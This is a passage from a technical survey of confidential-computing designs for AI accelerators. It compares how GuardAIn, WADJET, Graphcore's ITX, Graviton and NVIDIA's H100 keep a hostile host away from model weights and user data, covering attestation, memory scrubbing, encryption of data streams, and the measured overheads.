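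*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) protects the data addresses in a design for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Starting a matrix multiplication on the accelerator takes 12 register writes, which set the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes, some control settings and the start signal. A separate trusted board encrypts and authenticates all 12 together with a sequence number. A circuit in front of the accelerator holds them back until it has verified the whole job and confirmed that the job's sequence number is newer than any already accepted. The host therefore cannot change an address or rerun an old job.

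In tests with a language model, El-Hadedy's circuit let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated jobs. It added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job, or about 2 milliseconds per pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs. The circuit does not protect the data stored at the approved addresses, so it would have to work alongside memory locking and encryption.

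Designs that trust some software on the host can have that software issue the commands. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes how the confidential VM and an NVIDIA GPU encrypt and authenticate the commands and compiled routines that pass between them. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models on Arm devices, splits the NPU driver in two. The ordinary driver decides when each job runs, but it receives only an empty placeholder for a protected job. When the placeholder's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands the NPU to a small trusted driver, which has the real job. GuardAIn trusts nothing on the host, so the chip has to check commands that an attacker may have written.

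### Which parties could work together

A dishonest model owner could work with the host to try to steal the user's data. Task attestation does not prevent this, because the model owner writes the binaries and could approve one that copies the prompt into the output. In GuardAIn, the chip encrypts the output with K_D, so only the user can read the copied prompt.

The protection is less clear in training. GuardAIn lets binaries overwrite the model's memory, since training has to change the weights. Dhar and colleagues argue that a model owner would gain nothing from misusing this, because doing so would only corrupt the model or produce wrong results. But someone eventually receives the trained weights, and Dhar and colleagues do not say whose key protects those weights. If it is K_M, a dishonest model owner could hide copies of the training examples among the weights and recover them later.

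A binary could also leak data to the host through timing, for example by finishing quickly if a particular bit of the prompt is 0 and slowly if it is 1. GuardAIn's exclusion of side channels matters more when the model owner may be dishonest, because the owner could then design the model's code to leak data this way.

A dishonest data owner working with the host would want the weights. The overlap rule stops them from declaring the model's memory as output, and task attestation stops them from adding a copy task. Neither appears to stop them from changing the data addresses.

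If the model owner and the data owner collude, they cannot reach anyone else's data, because GuardAIn limits each chip to one user.

### What an approved model can still reveal

Random layer names hide labels such as "te_relu_1_1", which identifies a common activation function, but the host can still see how many layers the model has and how they connect. This reveals little about a model with a published design, such as Llama, but matters more to a company that considers its model's structure a trade secret.

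A data owner can also learn about a model by querying it normally. With enough answers, an attacker may be able to approximate its weights or work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Dhar and colleagues leave both attacks out of scope but note that the model owner can include operators that add noise to the inputs or refuse requests after a set number. Task attestation prevents the host from removing those operators.

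Bugs in the model owner's code are harder to deal with. An operator that reads past the end of its input could copy weights into the output, and a data owner might find a prompt that triggers the error. Task attestation would not catch this, because it confirms only that the model owner approved the code. Dhar and colleagues exclude such bugs too. They are a realistic concern. *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, reports that memory errors increasingly affect GPU programs, particularly in machine learning, because developers write these programs in languages such as C and C++ that do not prevent such errors. Their tool detects these errors on NVIDIA GPUs, and a model owner using Ascend chips would need something similar to find them before approving the code.

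## Graphcore IPU: closing the whole chip to the host until a reset

IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a design by Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore, closes the whole accelerator to the host before any secret arrives and reopens it only through a reset. Unlike in GuardAIn, the host doesn't place memory regions, so it cannot declare an output region that overlaps the weights.

Vaswani and colleagues first described ITX in 2022. The finished paper, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference. Unlike GuardAIn, ITX needed new hardware, which Graphcore included as an experiment in its GC200 chip. The additions take up less than 1 per cent of the chip and leave its cores and memory unchanged. In the configuration the paper tests, nothing on the host has to be trusted.

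### A chip that fetches its own data

The GC200 has 1,472 small processors, called tiles, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 MB on the chip. In ordinary use, the host can read and write this memory through a BAR. When a program runs, the tiles fetch their own input by sending read requests across PCIe to a buffer in host memory, and they write their results back to the same buffer.

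Graphcore's compiler plans the whole job in advance, including which tile stores what, when tiles exchange data and when they read from the host. The model owner compiles the program on a trusted machine, encrypts it and gives the host the ciphertext. The host also receives a job manifest, which lists the points where the chip will need new data or new keys. A host that ignores the manifest can make decryption fail, but it cannot make a layer read the weights as its input, which may be possible with GuardAIn.

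This puts the compiler in the trusted computing base. If the data owner does not trust the model owner, both can review the model's source code, compile it themselves and check that they get the same program.

ITX adds three things to this arrangement:

- Trusted mode is a setting that closes the chip's memory and configuration registers to the host.
- The Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a separate security chip on the same board, handles attestation and keys.
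- Encryption engines sit on the path between PCIe and the tiles.

### Entering trusted mode

The host starts the process by asking the CCU to create a TEE for a job. It passes along the manifest and each owner's public half of a key exchange. The sequence is then:

1. The CCU waits until no reads or writes between the host and the chip are still in progress.
2. It switches the chip into trusted mode. From here on, only the CCU and the board's own controller can reach the registers and tile memory from outside the chip.
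3. It scrubs all tile memory, using a hardware unit called the autoloader that can write to every tile.
4. It measures the configuration registers, including the one that turns on trusted mode.
5. It signs an attestation report covering the registers, the manifest, the owners' certificates and the small loading program that the tiles will run first.
6. Each owner checks the report and sends its data keys, encrypted so that only the CCU can read them.
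7. The CCU puts the model key into the encryption engines and the loading program onto the tiles. The tiles fetch the encrypted program from host memory, and the engines decrypt it on the way in.
8. The CCU loads the data keys and starts the job.

Vaswani and colleagues do not explain why each step comes where it does, but most of the order makes sense given what the host could do if the steps were rearranged. If the CCU scrubbed memory before the switch, the host could write its own code into the tiles after the scrub. If it measured the registers before the switch, the host could change them after the measurement, which is the time-of-check problem again. Waiting for traffic to finish prevents a write that the host sent before the switch from landing after the scrub.

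The scrub on entry mainly protects the new job's integrity. At that point no owner has released a key, so the chip holds none of the job's secrets.

The CCU generates the secret behind its attestation key when it first starts and never reveals that secret, even to the manufacturer. For training jobs, it also derives the key that will protect the finished model by combining random values from all the owners, so the key is fresh as long as one of them is honest. The attestation report identifies who will receive the model.

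### Leaving trusted mode

The host can ask for the job to end at any time. The CCU can also end it after a security exception, such as a failed tag check. Either way, the normal exit has four steps:

1. The CCU lets traffic between the host and the chip finish.
2. It scrubs tile memory with the autoloader.
3. It disables the keys in the encryption engines.
4. It resets the chip, which returns it to normal mode and gives the host access again.

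The host does not need this sequence to collect results, because the chip has already encrypted them and written them to host memory. If the host ends a job early, it loses the unfinished work and finds only scrubbed memory.

The chip can leave trusted mode only through a reset, so the host has no equivalent of an unmap or remap request that it could try to trigger at the wrong moment. One setting covers all of the tile memory. The drawback is that the whole chip is reserved for one job until the reset.

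### When the host forces a reset

Letting the host back into the GC200 after a reset is safe only if no secrets survive the reset. The host has two ordinary ways to reset the device. One resets everything on the board, including the link to the host. The other, which Vaswani and colleagues call a Newmanry reset, resets the chip's logic but leaves the physical links up. Neither scrubs tile memory, so secrets stored there could survive.

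In a normal exit, the CCU scrubs the memory before it triggers the Newmanry reset. A hard reset leaves the CCU no time to do this. It clears the CCU's own state and returns the chip to normal mode while the weights and training data may still be in the tiles, so only the broken link keeps the host from reaching them.

After a hard reset, the board controller has to restore that link, so ITX has the controller's firmware scrub tile memory before re-enabling the link. Unlike in a normal exit, trusted mode ends before the scrub, but this is safe because the host cannot reach the memory until the scrub is over.

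This protection depends on the board controller's firmware. The attestation evidence includes a measurement of that firmware, so an owner can refuse to send keys to a board with an unknown version. The designers also wired the reset pins of the CCU, the controller and the chip together, so an attacker cannot restart the CCU alone and leave it with no record of a job still in the tiles.

### Decrypting data on its way into the chip

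ITX decrypts data between the PCIe connection and the tiles, so a prompt or a training image is already decrypted when it reaches tile memory. GuardAIn instead holds the data in memory as ciphertext until a lock is in place.

The data travels in frames of up to 1 KB, the largest read that the chip supports over PCIe. Each frame starts with a 16-byte nonce and ends with a 16-byte tag, which leaves up to 992 bytes for the encrypted contents. One read works like this:

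1. A tile sends a request for a frame in host memory.
2. An encryption engine looks up which key belongs to that tile's data and adds the key's number to the request.
3. The chip's PCIe block stores the key number, along with a flag marking the reply as encrypted, in a table on the chip. The request goes to the host.
4. The encrypted frame comes back, and the PCIe block attaches the stored key number and flag.
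5. The engine decrypts the frame with AES-GCM and checks its tag. The plaintext goes into the tile's memory.

The key number and the flag come from the chip's own table, so the host cannot choose the key for a reply or get unencrypted data accepted without a check. For writes, the engine encrypts each outgoing frame and adds a tag before it reaches host memory.

Plaintext therefore exists only in memory that the host cannot access at any point during the job, and ITX does not need a separate lock for each query. The host can still see when frames cross PCIe and how many.

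There are four engines, two for each direction. Each handles 16 GB per second, more than twice the combined peak of GuardAIn's four AI CPUs. The dedicated hardware also leaves the IPU's processors free to run the model.

Each engine can hold 16 keys at a time, so Vaswani and colleagues suggest that an inference service with a few regular customers could give each customer a key. With a large and changing set of customers, the chip would have to swap keys too often. For this case they propose a trusted front end, running in a TEE on an ordinary processor, which would decrypt incoming requests and re-encrypt them in batches under fewer keys. That would bring some processor software back inside the trust boundary, though it could run on a different machine from the IPU's host. Vaswani and colleagues tested only training, so the speed of either arrangement is unknown.

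### How nonces expose replayed frames

A valid tag does not prove that a frame is the one the tile requested, because the host could replay an old frame or send two in the wrong order.

To catch this, the compiler gives every frame a nonce that identifies its place in the job. For program code, the nonce combines the type of data, the chip and tile numbers, and the frame's position in the sequence. For training data, it combines the type of data, the data stream's number, and the frame's position. The program on the tile can work out the next frame's nonce without the host's help and compares it with the nonce in the frame that arrives.

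Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the format with a single sequence in which an image fills frames 1 to 4 and a model fills frames 5 to 7. Suppose a tile has received frames 1 and 2 and requests frame 3:

| What the host returns | Tag check in the engine | Nonce check on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 3 | Passes | Passes (3 = 3), and the tile uses the data |
| Frame 2 again | Passes | Fails (2 ≠ 3) |
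| Frame 4, out of order | Passes | Fails (4 ≠ 3) |
| Frame 6, from the model, if it has the same key | Passes | Fails (6 ≠ 3) |
| Frame 2 with its nonce changed to 3 | Fails | Not reached |
| Frame 3 with altered contents | Fails | Not reached |

Relabelling frame 2 does not work because the nonce is an input to both the decryption and the tag. Any failed check raises a security exception, which the CCU handles. If the host redirects the tile's reads to a different part of host memory, the same checks fail because the data there will have the wrong nonce or no valid tag.

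Training normally reads the same images many times. The data owner encrypts each frame only once and the chip decrypts it repeatedly, so these reads don't cause dangerous nonce reuse.

During training, the chip outputs checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights from which it can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint contains new data for the same positions. In *Streaming Data to Multi-Tile Processing System*, a Microsoft patent application on these encrypted streams, Wilkinson, Osborne and colleagues (2026) add two counters to the nonce, one that goes up each time the job resumes and one that goes up with each checkpoint saved. Frame 1 of the second checkpoint therefore has a different nonce from frame 1 of the first.

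The nonces do not guarantee that a restarted job uses its latest checkpoint. The chip would need trusted permanent storage to record which checkpoint is the latest, and Vaswani and colleagues leave this out of scope. But the attestation report identifies the checkpoint the job will start from, so owners who keep their own record of the latest one can refuse an old one.

### What the tests measured

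Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers, ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They ran each job on one IPU with and without ITX, and the protected models were as accurate as the unprotected ones. The slowdown ranged from 58 per cent for the smallest model to 3 per cent for the largest.

| Model | Images per second without ITX | Images per second with ITX | Total time without ITX | Total time with ITX | Added time |
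|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58 seconds | 92 seconds | 34 seconds (58%) |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 181 seconds | 207 seconds | 26 seconds (14%) |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 1,089 seconds | 1,123 seconds | 34 seconds (3%) |

The paper gives total times only for ResNet-110. The other total times can be calculated from the speeds, since each run went through 50,000 training images 32 times.

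The TEE adds about half a minute in every case, whether the job takes one minute or eighteen. This fits the paper's breakdown, which attributes 96 per cent of the overhead to starting and ending the TEE and only 4 per cent to encryption while the job runs. The paper summarises the overhead as less than 5 per cent, which, with a fixed overhead of 34 seconds, holds for any job longer than about 11 minutes. The percentage would be much higher for a service that started a new TEE for each short job.

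The tests are weaker evidence about the encryption engines, because they put little load on them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 bytes if each value takes one byte. At 27,430 images per second, the chip reads about 84 MB per second, while the two incoming engines can handle 32 GB per second. Even at four bytes per value, the images would use only about 1 per cent of that capacity. The low overhead therefore applies to this workload, but a job that moves far more data across PCIe could behave differently.

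Vaswani and colleagues also compared the IPU with a 48-core confidential VM on an AMD server, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The protected IPU was 13 to 17 times faster, mostly because it is an AI accelerator and the AMD chip is a general-purpose processor. Without protection on either side, the IPU was 12 to 20 times faster. The comparison still shows how much speed a data owner would have given up in 2020 by using a processor's TEE, which was the main alternative when Graphcore made the test board.

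### What the prototype left out

The tests used one of the two IPUs on a development board. The GC200's 900 MB of memory is enough for these classifiers but not for a typical language model. Llama-2-7B, with 14 GB of weights, would need at least 16 chips. A single chip could instead read the weights from host memory for each pass through the model, but the transfer would take more than 0.4 seconds per pass even at the engines' full speed.

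The prototype does not encrypt the links between IPUs, so an attacker with physical access could read or change the data that passes between them. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later chip could have encryption engines on these links too.

Even with one IPU, the CCU is a separate chip, and it sends the keys to the IPU across the board. Someone who tapped this connection could steal the keys and decrypt everything the host has stored. They could also falsify the measurement of the board controller's firmware, on which the protection after a hard reset depends. The threat model otherwise covers attackers with physical access to the server, so trusting these wires is a large exception. Moving the CCU's functions onto the IPU would remove the need for this exception.

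The prototype also lacks a check on the program. In the full design, the tiles hash the decrypted program, and the CCU compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The paper lists this check as not implemented, but the slides for the talk by Vaswani and colleagues include it without that caveat.

The missing check matters most when the model owner is dishonest. The tags and nonces still prove that the code came from someone with the model key and that every piece is in its place. But the model owner has that key, and could show the data owner one program and give the host another. A tile's program marks which outgoing packets to encrypt, and the engines pass unmarked packets through unchanged, so the substitute program could leak the data in plaintext. The paper does not describe this attack, but nothing else in the prototype appears to prevent it.

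The prototype's compiler also puts code, data and results into a single key region, so the tests did not exercise the separate keys meant to isolate several owners from one another. Restarting from a protected checkpoint was not ready either.

### Ending a job that spans several chips

When several IPUs are linked, all of them must scrub their memory before any returns to normal mode. Suppose linked chips A and B work on one job. If A scrubs its memory and returns to normal mode while B still holds plaintext, the host can load its own program onto A. That program could then read B's memory across the link.

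A Graphcore patent, *Terminating Distributed Trusted Execution Environment via Self-Isolation* (2023), covers a way to prevent this. Each chip cuts itself off from its neighbours before it gives up its own protection:

1. The chip stops accepting traffic from its neighbours.
2. It stops the job and blocks data exchange with the host.
3. It overwrites its tile memory with zeros.
4. It resets, which erases its encryption keys and ends its part of the TEE.
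5. It asks to reopen its links. A link carries data again only after the chips at both ends have asked.

The last condition protects a chip that takes longer to wipe its memory. If A finishes before B, A can reopen only its own end of the link, and B's end stays closed until B has finished.

The shutdown can spread along the row without a host command to every chip. A can send B a message before closing the link, or B can detect that the regular signals on the link have stopped. B then isolates itself, and C detects that B has gone and does the same. For this to be safe, B must close its end before A completes its reset. Wiping A's memory gives B some time, but the patent text does not say how long the wipe or B's isolation takes.

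The patent's main claim requires a chip to isolate itself before its TEE ends and to erase its data before its links reopen. The erasure can come before or after the TEE ends. A narrower claim covers chips that end the TEE first, provided they have already blocked the host. This matches what happens when the security controller itself is reset. Circuits on the accelerator close the links to its neighbours and the host, then erase the keys. After restarting, the controller wipes the memory and only then reopens the links.

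IPQwery's *Graphcore Limited*, a listing of the company's patents, confirms that Graphcore owns the US patent. Graphcore applied for it on 13 July 2021 and received it on 16 May 2023. The four inventors include Vaswani and Volos, who both worked at Microsoft.

Graphcore received a companion patent on the same day for a method that uses confirmation messages instead. Each chip wipes its memory and then issues a message with a MAC, made with a key that the chips' security controllers share. The host carries these messages between the controllers, and a chip resets only after it has confirmation from all its neighbours. The host cannot forge a message without the key. It can withhold one, but then the chips stay in the TEE. A failed chip cannot confirm anything, so it isolates itself, and its neighbours stop waiting for its message.

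Neither patent is evidence that the method works in practice, since the published tests used only one IPU.

### From prototype to patents

Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "significant work remains to turn our work into production". Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a US patent on the design's encrypted data streams from July 2025, and the European Patent Office published Microsoft's application on the same subject in May 2026. But that application also has a date of 13 July 2021, so it is better evidence of continued interest in owning the idea than of new engineering.

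In the slides for their 2023 talk, Vaswani and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had since added confidential computing to its accelerators. Unlike ITX, NVIDIA's version relies on a confidential VM on the host to set up the secure connection to the GPU.

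## Graviton: transferring GPU memory page by page between tenants

Graviton lets several tenants, customers who do not trust one another, use a GPU at the same time. It controls access to each page of memory separately, whereas ITX closes off the whole chip. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed it in *Graviton* (2018), four years before Volos and Vaswani described ITX. Wang and colleagues date the formal study of TEEs for accelerators from this proposal.

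Graviton assumes much the same attacker as ITX. Unlike ITX and GuardAIn, it trusts part of the host, a CPU enclave. An enclave is a TEE that shields one application rather than a whole virtual machine. The tenant's application runs in the enclave along with the runtime, the library that turns the application's requests into GPU commands.

### What the driver may still decide

An ordinary GPU separates tenants with page tables, which map a program's virtual addresses to physical pages of GPU memory. The driver writes these tables across PCIe. A compromised driver can therefore map one tenant's page into the address space of another tenant or of a program the attacker runs on the same GPU.

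Giving each tenant a fixed share of memory would prevent this, but would waste any memory a tenant didn't use. With Graviton, the driver still selects which physical pages a tenant gets and at which virtual addresses, but it can no longer write the page tables itself. Instead, it submits each change to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives commands and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The command processor checks the change before making it.

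The GPU divides its memory into three regions:

- The host can read and write the unprotected region through a BAR.
- Only the GPU can access the protected region, which holds the tenants' code and data and also their page tables.
- Only the command processor can access the hidden region, where it keeps encryption keys and ownership records.

Each 4 KB page in the protected region has an 8-byte ownership record. It shows whether the page is free, who owns it, how many of the owner's command queues share it and whether the driver needs the owner's permission to take it away. The paper uses "locked" only for pages that require this permission, not for every page the host can't access. The records take up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

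When the driver asks to map a protected page for a tenant, the command processor accepts if the page is free or already belongs to that tenant, and refuses if it belongs to another tenant. Letting a tenant map a page it already owns allows its queues to share data. After accepting a request, the command processor updates the page table and discards cached translations, which the driver would normally do.

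Before the driver can unmap a tenant's page, the tenant's enclave must give it a message authentication code (MAC) over the queue, the address and the size. The MAC also depends on a counter, so the driver cannot reuse an old one.

The driver sends its requests through a special queue that cannot issue copy or compute commands and can configure other queues but not itself. If the queue could configure itself, the driver could name a tenant's page as a page table for that queue, then use page-table commands to overwrite the tenant's data.

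### One page, from free to free

Before it sends any data, the enclave gives the GPU a public key. The command processor generates a secret key for the tenant's commands, encrypts it with the public key and returns it with signed evidence of the GPU's firmware version and debugging settings. A page of the tenant's memory then goes through these stages:

1. **Free.** The page is in the protected region, so the host cannot read it directly. The driver could still map it for a GPU program of the attacker's.
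2. **Assigned.** The enclave asks for memory and the driver picks the page. The command processor confirms that it is free, records the tenant as its owner and maps it.
3. **Filled with ciphertext.** The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted data from host memory.
4. **Decrypted.** A routine on the GPU checks the data and writes the plaintext over the ciphertext.
5. **Used.** The tenant's routines compute on the page.
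6. **Scrubbed.** The enclave has the GPU overwrite the page.
7. **Released.** The enclave computes the MAC that permits unmapping. The command processor checks it, removes the mapping and marks the page free.

The host loses direct access when the GPU sets up its memory regions, before stage 1. It can still reach the page through a GPU program it controls until stage 2, so it has no access by the time the ciphertext arrives. The driver may give the page to another tenant only after stage 7.

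In stage 2, the enclave must also check how many of the new pages are protected. The command processor lets the driver put some unprotected pages in a tenant's address space for tasks such as synchronisation, so the command processor returns an authenticated summary with this count. If the enclave ignored the summary, the driver could supply a page that the host can read, and the GPU would later decrypt the weights there.

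In the normal sequence, the enclave must also scrub the memory. As Volos and colleagues describe it, the unmapping command changes the page table and the ownership record but does not clear the data. The enclave must therefore wait for the overwrite to finish before it permits the unmapping.

The driver may also destroy a tenant's queue without the enclave's permission, because a crashed enclave cannot give it. The command processor then finds the pages that only this queue uses, unmaps and clears them, and flushes the caches. A hostile driver could do this in the middle of a job, but the tenant would lose only its work and its data would not be exposed.

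Volos and colleagues do not explain what happens to memory if the host resets the whole GPU. Untrusted host software sets the sizes of the memory regions at start-up, and they say this can affect only availability. That is true only if a reset also clears memory. Otherwise, the host could restart the GPU with a smaller protected region and read old plaintext from pages that are no longer protected.

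### Copying data from the enclave to the GPU

Stages 3 and 4 are part of a secure copy protocol, which works as follows:

1. The runtime copies the decryption routine, unencrypted, into protected memory that already belongs to the tenant. The command processor hashes it there, and the enclave compares the hash with its own.
2. The enclave encrypts the data with a fresh key and puts the ciphertext in ordinary host memory.
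3. It sends the GPU an encrypted command to copy the ciphertext into the tenant's pages.
4. It sends a second encrypted command to start the decryption routine. This command contains the data's address, its key and the expected tag.
5. The routine computes the tag from the ciphertext and decrypts the data only if the tags match.

The host could alter the routine on its way to the GPU, but not after the command processor has hashed it. The data's address is inside an encrypted command, so the host cannot redirect the routine to other data. In GuardAIn, the host may be able to do so.

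The paper explains the protocol only for data going into the GPU. Slides by Volos and colleagues give the general rule that plaintext may exist only inside the two TEEs, so the GPU has to encrypt results before copying them out. The host still cannot access the page that held the results.

Graviton protects commands with AES-GCM, using a counter as the nonce so that the GPU can detect missing, repeated or reordered commands. Each queue has its own counter, but all of a tenant's queues share one key. If two counters start at the same number and the nonce contains nothing else, their queues will use the same nonces. The paper does not specify whether the nonce also identifies the queue.

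The enclave sees the data before encryption and the results after decryption, so a flaw in it or in the processor's TEE would expose both, even if the GPU worked correctly. The enclave must also verify the GPU's evidence, keep the keys secret and issue the right commands. Volos and colleagues listed removing the need for a CPU TEE as future work, and ITX later did this.

Wang and colleagues criticise Graviton for protecting individual commands without verifying the order of a model's layers, which they say lets a malicious host reorder tasks. Graviton's counters should prevent such reordering within a queue. The criticism applies better when a model owner and a data owner distrust each other, because Graviton does not let each of them separately approve the commands that the enclave issues.

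### Testing a GPU that did not exist

Volos and colleagues could not reprogram the command processor of an existing GPU, so they emulated the new commands on NVIDIA cards and reported results for the GTX Titan Black. They translated each new command into a series of ordinary commands that interrupted the host, where software reconstructed the new command and carried it out. The ownership checks therefore ran on the host, even though they were meant to protect against it. The tests are evidence of Graviton's speed, but not of whether its protection holds against an attack. The application also did not run inside a real enclave.

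| Workload | Overhead | What contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing an image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 17% | Authenticating commands for many short routines, and copying data |
| Training a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits | 33% | A larger share of time spent on secure copying |
| Pricing financial options | 26% | Creating the protected context and loading code, among other costs |

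Volos and colleagues identify encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU as the main source of overhead. They describe the 17 to 33 per cent range as low, but the 17 per cent figure assumes a hardware engine for decrypting commands, which the test cards did not have. With software decryption, the classifier's training slowed by 53 per cent and its testing by 57 per cent. To estimate the effect of an engine, they sent the commands to the GPU unencrypted and added a short delay. They estimated that decryption would take about 30 nanoseconds per launch with the engine, compared with 3 microseconds in software.

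Graviton took 177 milliseconds to copy 64 MB securely, compared with 11 without protection. About half of that time was spent on AES decryption on the GPU, which had no special instructions for it. One of ITX's engines would need about 4 milliseconds to decrypt the same amount.

Checking ownership took much less time, though it took longer for larger amounts of memory. For a request covering eight 4 KB pages, the checks took 14 microseconds. For eight 128 KB pages, they took 297 microseconds because the command processor had to check 256 records.

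Volos and colleagues consider their emulation conservative because a real command processor would not have to reach its records across PCIe. But they did not measure the time that running the application in an enclave could add, so their figures are rough and could be too high or too low. It is also unclear how much new hardware Graviton would need. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) argue that most of Graviton could be firmware because modern GPUs have a programmable control processor.

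### The price of sharing

Graviton keeps about 1.5 million ownership records on a 6 GB card, and its page tables, sharing counts and command counters must match them. A single wrong record could give one tenant's page to another. A whole-device lock such as ITX's depends on one setting, and no other tenant is on the device if something goes wrong. Graviton's records take 8 bytes per page, so an 80 GB accelerator would need about 160 MB of them.

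The ownership check may also miss a mistake within one tenant's memory. Because a tenant's queues can share pages, the driver can apparently use the same page for two of the tenant's buffers. Writes to one buffer could then overwrite the other and corrupt the results, though this would not reveal anything to other tenants. The enclave receives a hash of the page addresses to confirm intended sharing, but the paper does not describe a check for unintended overlap.

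Graviton also prevents the driver from moving a tenant's pages to close gaps between them, so free memory can become fragmented. Volos and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The benefit of sharing an accelerator depends on the workload. Dhar and colleagues argue that dividing an accelerator gives each tenant less memory bandwidth and slows its responses, which matters for chatbots. Graviton suits smaller jobs better, since several can fit in memory together. Its tenants cannot share pages, so they cannot all use one copy of a language model. A service could instead handle all its users in one protected context, but they would all have to trust the enclave that runs it.

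Sharing also gives attackers more opportunities to use side channels. Hunt and colleagues showed that a hostile host can learn about an image without reading any data, by timing each GPU routine that processes it. Their attack distinguished between two classes of image with 78 per cent accuracy. Tenants running at the same time could also observe one another's use of caches and memory bandwidth, so Hunt and colleagues suggest that a cautious design would run only one tenant at a time. Page ownership would still be useful on such a GPU, because several tenants could keep their data in memory while taking turns to compute.

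## NVIDIA GPUs: a protected memory region and encrypted copies

Volos and colleagues had to emulate Graviton because they could not change NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA later built confidential computing into its Hopper-generation H100, the first commercial GPU to have it. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, an index of the company's technical posts, dates early access to July 2023 and the announcement of general access to April 2024.

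Graviton records an owner for every page of GPU memory, whereas the H100 divides its memory into two regions. Most of the memory is a protected region that holds code and data in plaintext, and a small part stays open to the host. The host loses access to the protected region when the GPU starts in confidential mode and cannot regain it without a reset.

NVIDIA adapted this idea from copy protection for films. Its earlier GPUs could keep decrypted video frames in a special region of memory. Any engine other than the display hardware that read from that region would fault if it then tried to write outside it.

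### Turning on confidential mode

The host decides whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's white paper on the design, describes the change of mode as follows:

1. The host changes a setting on the card, either over PCIe or through the server's management controller. The setting has no effect yet.
2. The host resets the GPU.
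3. During the reset, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory.
4. The GPU's firmware scrubs the memory and registers and sets up a firewall against the host.
5. The host can now assign the GPU to a confidential VM.

Turning the mode off requires the same kind of reset, so the host gets the memory back only after the scrub. The lock also defends against cold-boot attacks, in which an attacker restarts a machine to read the data left in its memory.

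A dishonest host could leave confidential mode off or select a third mode, for developers, that keeps the encryption but enables the performance counters that the normal confidential mode disables. The GPU's attestation report shows which mode is on, so the VM can refuse to use the GPU if confidential mode is off or the developer mode is on.

### What the firewall blocks

The firewall blocks the host from accessing the protected region and most of the GPU's control registers. It also blocks access from other GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The server's management controller can still read basic information about the card's health.

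In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, first circulated in 2025, Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall on an H100. They read the whole 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, in both normal and confidential modes. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned something else. The host needs some registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what these locations do, and the researchers ask it to explain them.

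Once the H100's compute engines have accessed the protected region, any attempt to reach other memory causes a fault. This prevents a program on the GPU from copying secrets into unprotected memory, where the host could read them. Programs can move data into or out of the region only through the copy engines, whose hardware encrypts whatever leaves.

### One prompt and its answer

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a language model already loaded on an H100. The model's server software runs in a confidential VM, which has sole use of the GPU.

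1. The prompt reaches the VM over an encrypted internet connection. The VM decrypts it and converts it into tokens in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver software in the VM encrypts the tokens with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext and its tag in a bounce buffer. The host can read and alter this buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext across PCIe by DMA.
4. The copy engine decrypts the data into the protected region and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, the transfer fails.
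5. The compute engines run the model on the plaintext and produce the next token.
6. A copy engine encrypts that token under a different key and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer.
7. The driver software moves the ciphertext into the VM's private memory, checks it and decrypts it.

The server repeats the last three steps for each token, then sends the answer to the user over the encrypted connection.

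Gu and colleagues confirmed parts of this path. They saw NVIDIA's CUDA software, which applications use to run work on the GPU, request separate keys for each direction and call a standard encryption library. But much of CUDA is closed-source, so they had to infer how it handles a program's data and launch settings.

### Where the safe order lies

With the H100, the host can reach the bounce buffer but not the protected region, and this does not change until the next reset. GuardAIn instead removes and restores the host's access for each request.

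| Step | GuardAIn | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Host access ends | For each query's input and output | Once, in the reset that turns on confidential mode |
| Confirmation | The memory manager acknowledges the lock | The attestation report shows that the mode is on |
| Decryption | In place, after the lock | During the copy into the protected region |
| Encryption of results | In place, before the unlock | During the copy out |
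| Scrub | After each query, for the inputs | When the driver frees memory, and in the reset |
| Host access returns | After each query | After another reset, once the scrub is complete |

As with ITX, the host has no unlock step that it could trigger at the wrong moment. The drawback is that the data is stored twice, as ciphertext in the bounce buffer and as plaintext on the GPU. However, the bounce buffer is in host memory, which is usually more plentiful than GPU memory.

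Memory that the driver frees during a session also needs scrubbing, because another program in the same VM may use it next. The driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which checks them and overwrites the pages with zeros. Gu and colleagues found that the signal reporting completion has no such protection, so the host could tamper with it. If a false signal made the driver reuse a page before it was overwritten, the host still couldn't read the old data, but another program in the VM might be able to.

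### Attestation and the ready state

Before a job starts, the driver in the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive all the keys for their traffic. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys, including 32 for the copy engines.

A program in the VM then verifies the GPU's attestation report and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificates. If both checks pass, the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state, and CUDA programs can run.

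The ready state is a local safeguard set by software in the VM, and it proves nothing to a remote user. A remote owner has to check evidence from both the VM and the GPU before releasing any secrets. NVIDIA's 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both sets of evidence together, after which the owner can send the VM the key for an encrypted model.

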